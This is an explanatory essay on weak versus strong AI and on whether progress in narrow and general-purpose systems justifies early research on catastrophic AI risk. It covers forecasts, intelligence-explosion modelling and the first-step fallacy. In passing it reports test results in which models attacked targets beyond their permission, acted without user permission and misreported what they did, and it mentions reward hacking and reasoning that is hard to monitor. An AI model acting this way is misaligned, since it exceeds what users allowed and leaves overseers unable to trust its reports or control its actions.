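# Weak AI progress as a reason to study the risks of strong AI

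## What are weak and strong AI, and what is inferred from one to the other?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide it into weak and strong AI. Weak AI, also called narrow AI, is competent at one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Strong AI would match or exceed humans across most cognitive tasks, but it would not have to be conscious. Researchers usually use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for strong AI at roughly human level and "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain.

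People who worry about strong AI have often pointed to the successes of weaker systems as a reason to study its dangers early. When a program beats the champion at Go or helps to prove a theorem, they conclude that there is less time to prepare than most people assume. Their argument combines a forecast about technology, a judgement about danger and an assumption about how research works. A person can accept some of these and reject the rest.

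The founders of the field, in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly wanted to build strong AI. But *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) states that all AI systems in practical use were narrow until very recently. Ben Goertzel's practical test of narrowness is whether a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a system to keep it working as well when the task or setting changes a little. His edited book brought the term AGI into wider use, but the term is older. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001.

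### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle used "weak" and "strong" AI in a different sense, which still causes confusion. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how humans understand them. Both are claims about what programs are, not about how many tasks a system can do.

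Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one set of symbols to another by shape. By following the rules, he gives answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors, and would still understand no Chinese.

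Philosophers still dispute that exchange, but the danger of AI hardly depends on who is right. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the room could also plan a fraud or find the weak point in a bank's software, it would harm its victims just as much even if nobody inside understood the plan. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, also set Searle's sense of strong AI aside on practical grounds. Scientists can test what a machine does, but they have no agreed method for finding out whether it is conscious.

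### Three systems on one scale

Breadth and skill are separate measurements. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article by Musser, compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text and were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues had earlier put the same two measurements on a grid. One axis runs from narrow to general, and the other ranks performance against adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone.

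The chess engine Stockfish is in the narrow column at the superhuman level. It only takes a position and returns a move. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is in the same cell. It is hardly broader than Stockfish, though it has mattered far more to science than any chess program.

Language models appear on both sides of the grid. Morris and colleagues put the 2023 version of ChatGPT in the general column at the lowest level, "Emerging", which means roughly as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. They also put that year's best language models in the narrow column, as "Competent" at short essays and simple coding. Unlike Stockfish, which can play only chess, these general-purpose models can each handle many kinds of task. Google's Gemini 3 models, for instance, topped a set of rankings that covered chess, poker and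 the social deduction game Werewolf, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

The division between weak and strong AI has since become more awkward. OpenAI released the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The September model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, were extremely uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of multistep office work across several applications. The model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It would be very unusual for a human mathematician of that quality to fail more than half of routine office workflows.

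Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI that is highly competent at some tasks and highly error-prone at neighboring ones, with users unable to tell in advance which to expect. A single score can hide this jaggedness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records a best result of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its internal reasoning between steps.

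Researchers disagree about whether such a model is weak or strong. Goertzel argued in 2023 that language models are narrow AI, and that their narrowness is hard to see because their "closed scope" covers a large share of the tasks that people have put on the internet. The prime-number result seems to conflict with this view, since nobody had posted the proof, though a defender could reply that proving theorems is itself a common task on the internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had arrived with the first language models, because people can ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called the new model meaningful progress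 towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more radical objection: human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense either, so defining general intelligence by the human standard is self-contradictory. That may be a fair complaint about the word "general", but it does little to weaken the argument about risk, which requires only a machine roughly as versatile as people, however specialised people are.

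It is sensible to treat breadth as a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades it in levels, the highest of which is a "fully general" system. Burnell and colleagues instead propose profiling a system by testing it on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting for each the share of a representative sample of educated adults that it outperforms. Under either scheme, a current general-purpose model is neither weak in the old sense nor clearly strong, and evidence about it does not automatically apply to Stockfish, or vice versa.

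Official labels don't help settle the matter. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out, the order keeps the existing legal definition. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, so it would include a spam filter.

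### The risk

Strong AI risk is the chance that strong AI causes a catastrophe. People might lose control of a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. They might keep control and use the system to do enormous harm, for example by breaking into the computers that run a country's power grid. Or the system might do what its owners ask and still disrupt economies and institutions faster than anyone can adjust. Morris and colleagues list the abilities that make some researchers fear AGI in particular: it might deceive and manipulate people, accumulate resources, outwit humans in many domains and improve itself. These dangers are all conjectures about machines that do not yet exist in the form people fear, but misalignment remains an unsolved technical problem. According to Infobae, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic,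 acknowledged in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence share its builders' values.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference from weak AI to early research runs as follows.

1. Weak systems are improving quickly.
2. This makes strong AI more likely, or likely sooner.
3. Strong AI could be catastrophic.
4. Preparation takes a long time.
5. So research should begin now.

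For present purposes "weak systems" has to include general-purpose models that fall short of strong AI, since most of the recent progress is theirs.

How quickly AI systems improve depends on the measure. OpenAI reports that scores rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench and from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* noted that the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and is run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, stayed flat at about 61. Few people deny that progress over several years has been fast, but the choice of measure matters more when inferring a trend from a single release.

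The inference from progress to strong AI is criticized much more heavily. Goertzel granted in 2023 that language models could do things many experts had thought impossible without human-level AI. But he denied that improving them step by step was a workable route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, and he thought they called for quite different policies from those that a nearer approach to AGI would need. Critics call the mistake he was warning against the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. Whether strong AI will come and when it will come are also separate questions. Someone who has always been certain that it will come one day may still learn a good deal from a new result about when.

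Recent progress in weak AI can make research on the risks more urgent by shortening the expected time until strong AI. Suppose preparation takes 15 years. If strong AI is 40 years away, research can wait 25 years. If recent successes persuade people that it is 20 years away, research can wait only five. But if preparation takes 40 years, research should begin at once even on the original forecast, so the successes aren't needed to make the case. If preparation takes five years, research can wait under both forecasts. Progress in weak AI therefore changes the decision only for people whose estimates of preparation time fall between these extremes, or who are uncertain enough that a shorter forecast makes being late a serious possibility.

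The argument also assumes that early research is of some use, which the five steps don't state. If nobody can learn anything about controlling strong AI until it exists, starting now would achieve nothing, even if preparation takes a long time.

### What progress might be a signal of

An observation is a signal of something if it is more probable when that thing is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the signal is. Suppose an AI proof of a famous theorem in 2026 had a 60% chance if strong AI will arrive by 2040, and a 20% chance if it will not. The ratio is 3, so someone who began at even odds on strong AI by 2040 should move to three to one, or 75%. But the same proof may be about equally probable whether or not strong AI will be hard to control. In that case the ratio is near 1, and the proof gives almost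 no reason to change one's mind about control.

Progress in weak AI might therefore be evidence about when strong AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or how useful safety research is today, and it can be evidence about one of these without being evidence about the others. Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Their ten faculties cover only ability, and a system's willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values need separate tests.

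A more capable model can be less unruly than its predecessor, as GPT-6 Astra was in tests by OpenAI. The company gave both models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible, and checked whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. The predecessor, running without the safeguards of the public version, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra also crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so a malicious user could do more harm with it, and its written reasoning became harder to monitor. The good behaviour also did not carry over reliably to the next version. According to Infobae, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because in tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

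The value of research can also vary independently of when strong AI arrives. A researcher who expects strong AI in 50 years may still want to study today's models, because they already show faults such as reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success) and experiments on them are cheap. A colleague who expects strong AI in three years, from an unpublished design, has more reason to be afraid but may see less point in experiments on current models, since that design could work quite differently.

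## Who has argued from recent progress to early study of the risks?

The argument reached a wide audience on 11 January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank about a year old, released an open letter on AI. Galef (2015) summarized the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* as saying that rapid progress was making it timely to study how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The letter followed a private conference in Puerto Rico, which also produced a set of research priorities, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter.

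### Surprise at separate successes

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) pointed to "remarkable successes in various component tasks", among them speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and walking robots. It gave an economic reason to expect more. Once a technology earns money, even a small improvement is worth a large sum, which attracts investment. It concluded that "the progress in AI research makes it timely" to work on the benefits of AI as well as its abilities.

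This uses only the first and last of the five steps. The signatories did not mention strong AI, and the only dangers they named were "potential pitfalls". That probably helps explain the range of people who signed. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and is a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, signed alongside Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the people most worried about it. Ben Goertzel, who later denied that improving language models was a workable route to AGI, also signed. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in a companion paper also called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, argued that because AI might bring unprecedented benefits, it was worth investigating how to get them and avoid the pitfalls.

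The Future of Life Institute's explainer *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* contains all five steps, including the missing ones. It says that AI had recently reached many milestones that experts had thought, only five years earlier, were decades away, and that this led many of them to take seriously the possibility of superintelligence within their lifetimes. It adds that since the necessary safety research might itself take decades, "it is prudent to start it now".

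This version of the argument relies on a pattern of forecasting errors. If experts were too pessimistic about image recognition, they may be too pessimistic about strong AI as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) similarly argues that AI had once moved more slowly than some experts predicted, but that over the previous five years or so researchers had been "repeatedly surprised" by how quickly it advanced. This evidence is selective, because it counts the milestones that came early and leaves out any that experts expected but that did not arrive. The institute knew that people had oversold AI before. Its explainer quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which four founders of the field hoped that ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer.

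The institute's case depended less on the milestones than its presentation suggests. At the Puerto Rico conference, the median guess for human-level AI was 2045, thirty years away, though some researchers guessed hundreds of years. If safety research takes three decades, that median was a reason to start in 2015, regardless of progress in speech recognition. The institute also compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without believing their house will probably burn down. A non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest investment.

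The argument is weakest in its claim about how long safety research takes. The institute wrote that the robust design of superintelligent systems "will likely take decades", but nobody had a record of similar projects on which to base that estimate. Its FAQ gives a more modest reason to start early, which is to get a better sense of how much early progress is possible. This partly answers the worry that nobody can learn anything useful before strong AI exists, since trying to find out takes relatively few resources.

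### One method behind many successes

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a more demanding case in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This term is looser than "strong AI", because a system that sped up a few important sciences and could do little else might qualify.

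Karnofsky's colleague Daniel Dewey compiled the evidence, choosing results that had impressed or surprised academic researchers. That criterion excluded IBM Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and recent progress in self-driving cars. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On a standard speech test, transcription errors had dropped from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. A single system had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, without being tuned for each one. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether this was a surprise, given the money and hardware behind AlphaGo.

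Karnofsky thought it important that deep learning had contributed to all of these. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and it is not specific to images or games. He described two ways AI might advance. In one, every intellectual activity needs its own specialised insight, so success at Go is little evidence of success at science. In the other, a few broadly applicable methods bring rapid progress on almost everything. He thought most of the history of AI looked like the first, but recent results had added some evidence for the second. He called it "a live possibility" that deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for transformative AI.

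This is a better argument for step 2 than a count of surprises, because ten successes by one method are more likely if general methods exist, while ten successes by ten unrelated methods are about as likely either way.

Karnofsky had asked technical advisers to list the core problems that AI researchers still had to solve, and he said a longer or more varied list would have lowered his estimate. But the list was unpublished, and the three advisers he relied on most were friends of his who were early in their careers. One of them was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky admitted all this and did not expect to convince outsiders. He gave little weight to expert surveys, which he thought collected off-the-cuff answers, and he found hardly any useful trends to extrapolate.

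In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued from the forecast to making the subject a priority. He based his case for step 3 on expected value, since he saw a modest chance of an enormous loss and few people were working to prevent it. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, and he thought the risks did not apply to the systems of 2016.

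He had long suspected that early technical work would be wasted because transformative AI would use methods that had nothing in common with today's. A real chance that it would arrive within 20 years weakened that objection. Progress therefore gave him two reasons to start, since there might be less time and current systems were more likely to resemble transformative AI. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that a good deal of work was worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive. He would still have funded the field without the 20-year forecast, but at a lower priority.

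Karnofsky looked for critics before committing himself. He and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not know well and got 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is mild evidence at best, because a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, and most who did talk had not thought much about the subject.

### The official answers of 2016

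Two official studies that autumn considered the same advances and found much less cause for concern. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which a committee of the National Science and Technology Council rejected step 2. The committee saw a wide gap between narrow and general AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

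The committee's second reason did not depend on the forecast. It judged that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, while funding some research on longer-term questions.

A month earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Its panel reasoned that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to soon. It also stressed that AI applications were specialised and that each needed years of research and careful construction. This is Karnofsky's first picture of progress, and anyone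 who accepts it has little reason to treat a win at Go as a warning about strong AI.

The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The White House committee wanted some long-term research, and the institute in Puerto Rico had asked for a modest investment. Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that point. They disagreed mainly about how much weight to give a small chance of strong AI within 20 years. A foundation that makes long-term bets can reasonably build a programme on a 10% chance of something two decades away, even though an administration can reasonably leave it out of next year's policy.

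The committee's argument from identical policies fails once the long-term risk calls for something that today's problems do not, such as a method for overseeing systems that outperform their overseers. The Stanford panel's argument from specialisation has held up even less well, since general-purpose models now do many of the jobs that once needed separate systems. People who ran the study have also changed their emphasis. In April 2024 its founder, Eric Horvitz, and the chair of the 2016 panel, Peter Stone, published a set of recommendations with two colleagues. They wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) that AI could well make the coming decades as important a turning point as the industrial revolution was. This does not contradict the 2016 finding, which was about imminent threats, but it is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

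### From separate systems to general-purpose ones

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues first circulated *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024. Their case for steps 1 and 2 begins with companies racing to create "generalist AI systems" that match or exceed people in most cognitive work. Because companies were by then openly pursuing this goal, the argument no longer depended on extrapolating from Go to everything else.

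Bengio and colleagues supported this argument with figures on what goes into AI. Each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased effective training resources about tenfold a year. The largest companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would allow spending to keep tripling each year for four to six years. These figures don't measure what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues conceded that current systems still lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long those would take to develop. They therefore concluded only that the world must take seriously the possibility of highly powerful generalist systems within that decade or the next.

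Bengio and colleagues still cited narrow successes in their paper, such as superhuman play at strategy games and the prediction of protein structures, but only to show that AI progress need not stop at the human level. AlphaFold is good evidence for that, since a single superhuman system is enough to show that human ability is not a limit, at least in its own domain. The argument does not require AlphaFold to show that a more general system is on its way.

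The later steps also became more urgent. In 2015 the institute had assumed that safety research might take decades and that decades were probably available. Bengio and colleagues observed that the world took decades to confront climate change and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They did not know whether technical work could solve the main safety problems in time. But they estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and inferred from this neglect that more work might well make progress. For step 5 they argued that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A request that large is harder to defend as a modest, inexpensive precaution.

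### AI that does AI research

On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 researchers published a warning that centred on a different mechanism. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Horvitz, who had all signed the 2015 letter. It also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, though Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity.

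In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. As AI systems get better at research, they act as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better AI systems and so enlarges the workforce again. Because companies can deploy new software almost at once, this loop could run without waiting for new chip factories.

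Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. In the model used by Chan and colleagues, λ is how much progress increases with research labour, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, the labour supply grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Progress then accelerates when the ratio of λ to β, called *r*, is above 1. Averaging published estimates from three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress ends up more than ten times as fast as at the start.

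The result is fragile. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values of *r* below 1, at which progress slows down. The calculation also assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, and it ignores limits on computing power and data. Chan and colleagues discuss those limits separately, along with tasks that resist automation and training runs that can last three months or more. They report that the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an explosion if the computing power used for experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether it must grow that way.

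Observers also disagree about what AI-assisted research amounts to today. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some who see the start of a self-improvement loop and others who see better tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), humans still chose the research goals and validated the results in August 2026. Among the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The company staff know more about the newest systems, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in them.

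The idea of a loop is old. The institute's explainer cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing smarter AI is itself a cognitive task. But in that version strong AI comes first and then improves itself. Bengio and colleagues mentioned in passing that AI was already helping with programming and chip design. Chan and colleagues made that help central, which changed step 2. Progress in weak AI, which in 2015 was a sign that strong AI might be closer than people thought, is in 2026 also a possible cause of its arrival. A speech recogniser that beats human transcribers may change our estimate of when strong AI will arrive but has little effect on the date itself, whereas a system that does good AI research brings the date forward.

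Breadth therefore matters less than it used to. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at everything else would be weak AI by the usual definition, and it could still start the loop. For the same reason, most narrow successes matter less to the new argument than to the old one. Chan and colleagues write that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

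The proposed response has changed as well. Chan and colleagues still want safety research, but they mainly want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways of constraining an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They argue that preparation has to come first because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction. Its explainer favoured speeding up safety research over impeding the technology, but its *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks. These conclusions need stronger evidence than the 2015 letter did. If the warnings are wrong, money spent on safety research is a small loss, but limiting AI development would also delay cures and other benefits, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

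## Is it a fallacy to see a narrow success as a step towards strong AI?

Anyone who treats a new AI result as a sign that strong AI is closer assumes that the result is a step towards it. Critics have attacked this assumption since the 1960s and call it the first-step fallacy. Some mean only that most of the work remains after an early success, while others mean that the approach may not lead to strong AI at all.

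### Translators, alchemists and a monkey

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term, and early work on machine translation shows what he meant. In the 1950s programmers found it easy to build a mechanical dictionary, which converted a text into another language piece by piece. Many of them then felt that a working translator would follow soon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bar-Hillel as calling this an illusion, because researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on the work by then.

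Bar-Hillel made the point more generally in a talk that Dreyfus (1972) also quotes in *What Computers Can't Do*. He said that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. Dreyfus thought this was too generous. He argued that before calling something a first step, one needs a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and that the steps "may well be strides in the opposite direction".

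His main example was a set of programs that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had collected in a book in 1968. The most general program stored definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated that great intelligence would need about a million facts, and he admitted that the programs would bog down as their files grew. He still maintained that their narrow range did not show a lack of progress towards generality, because they were steps towards ways of handling knowledge. Dreyfus replied that the programs worked only because their programmers had put aside the real problem, which was how to organise a million facts so that a machine could find the relevant ones.

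Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and so kept trying to turn lead into gold. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said that seeing narrow successes as steps towards strong AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In 2012, Hubert added that calling something a first step presupposes a successful last one.

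The monkey is a persuasive image because everyone knows that the moon is far beyond the top of any tree. Nobody has comparable knowledge about strong AI, so in making the comparison Dreyfus assumed what he needed to show. He did try to show it in 1965, when he sorted intelligent activities into four areas and argued that success in one was no reason to expect success in another. He thought digital computers could manage rote tasks and simple formal ones such as checkers, but could manage chess and Go only to a small extent and could not manage activities that depend on unstated context, such as translating ordinary language. Seymour Papert of MIT answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that failing to imagine an algorithm is no reason to think none exists.

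Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, since they now do all of these things. But he was partly right to doubt that early successes were steps towards later ones. Chess programs won mainly by searching further ahead on faster machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, traces that approach back to a 1950 article by Claude Shannon, so the feeble early chess programs were first steps. Today's translation programs, by contrast, are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and they take almost nothing from the mechanical dictionary. In 1965 an observer could not easily have told which field's early methods would lead to later success.

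### Mitchell's continuum

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived the charge in the deep learning era. The first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She collected examples of people describing new systems as a first step towards strong AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense.

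She also gave a technical reason to doubt that a success means what it seems to. Deep-learning systems are prone to shortcut learning, in which they learn statistical patterns in the training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. A system can beat people on a test called "reading comprehension" by exploiting such patterns, then fail on passages that lack them. When this happens, the test result is poor evidence of reading ability, let alone of general intelligence.

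Her argument is less sweeping than the word "fallacy" suggests. She presented it at a workshop in March 2021, and *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarised it as the claim that a chess computer's intelligence *may* differ significantly from a person's, and that advances in one *may* not apply to the other. That is enough to show that we can't take the continuum for granted, but it does not show that there is no continuum.

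GPT-3 was the most disputed of her examples. A critical reply, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but objects to putting GPT-3 in the same class as a chess program. Its deliberately crude estimate is that if chess-like tasks are 0.001% of what a general intelligence can do, GPT-3 might be at 1%, which in orders of magnitude is closer to 100% than to 0.001%. This conclusion depends entirely on the choice of scale. In orders of magnitude, a system at 1% has come three-fifths of the way from chess to general intelligence, but it still has 99% of the tasks to go. Orders of magnitude are the right measure only if each tenfold increase in breadth takes about the same effort, which is more or less what Bar-Hillel denied.

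Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had a better reason for thinking that Mitchell was wrong about GPT-3. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. No chess program could do this, and learning new tasks quickly is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

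### Performance and competence

Brooks, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory until 2007, has a psychological explanation for why people overestimate first steps. When a person does something well, we can safely assume that they can do many related things. Someone who looks at a photograph and says that it shows a baby with a stuffed toy could also point to the baby's feet, and would know where to hold a bottle. We wrongly make the same assumption about machines. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, noted that the best image-labelling program of the time could produce that caption but could only roughly locate the baby in the picture. It could have given the same caption to a grotesque collage of baby parts.

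He later made this the first of his three laws of AI: when people see a system perform a task, they immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and the estimate is usually far too high. The law is a good corrective to headlines, but it concerns how observers reason and doesn't settle what a given system can do. Brooks went further in the same essay and wrote that language models cannot reason at all. That is very hard to reconcile with the new bound on gaps between prime numbers that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove in 2026. People can also underestimate a machine by assuming it lacks whatever its predecessors lacked.

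In 2015 Brooks compared fears of runaway AI to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were just around the corner. This comparison has the same weakness as the monkey analogy. Nobody has seen a warp drive, and physics may forbid one, whereas the human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence.

### Moravec's paradox

People also misjudge how much a machine has achieved when they go by how hard the task is for humans. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for something like a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin layer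 on top. Seeing and moving are mostly unconscious, and tasks such as walking feel easy because we are extremely good at them.

If Moravec was right, mastering Go is not a big step towards human-level AI just because people find the game hard. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. She cited the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades was much harder than Go for a machine, since it takes acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking.

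The paradox still holds for physical tasks. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that children of three or four can find their way around a cluttered house they have never visited and open doors with unfamiliar handles. No home robot had yet managed clutter and a single step, even in a laboratory demonstration. Dancing and somersaulting humanoids did not impress him, because their makers had trained them for the exact floors and walls where they performed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks still knew of no robot that could repeatedly and reliably help a frail person out of bed or onto a toilet.

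The idea that what is easy for humans is hard for machines holds much less well for language. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that people do without much thought and that machines find hardest. Within two years chatbots were holding conversations with millions of people. So the fact that a task is easy for humans and currently hard for machines doesn't reliably predict how soon machines will do it either.

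Ngo pointed out that the paradox also counts against complacency, because if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be easy too. Ngo's suggestion has turned out to be right for mathematics, although in 2021 a sceptic could reasonably have answered that mathematics is open-ended, while chess and Go are finite games with a fixed set of moves. Progress in mathematics matters more to the argument about risk than the failures of household robots do. A system that cannot carry a parcel upstairs could still break into a power company's computers or speed up AI research, since both tasks are closer to mathematics than to housework.

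### One skill and its neighbours

Mitchell has changed her emphasis as AI systems have changed. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she acknowledged astounding progress, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She no longer compares the leading systems to chess computers. She now claims that even within one broad model, success at one task is a surprisingly poor guide to performance on closely related tasks. She writes that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI.

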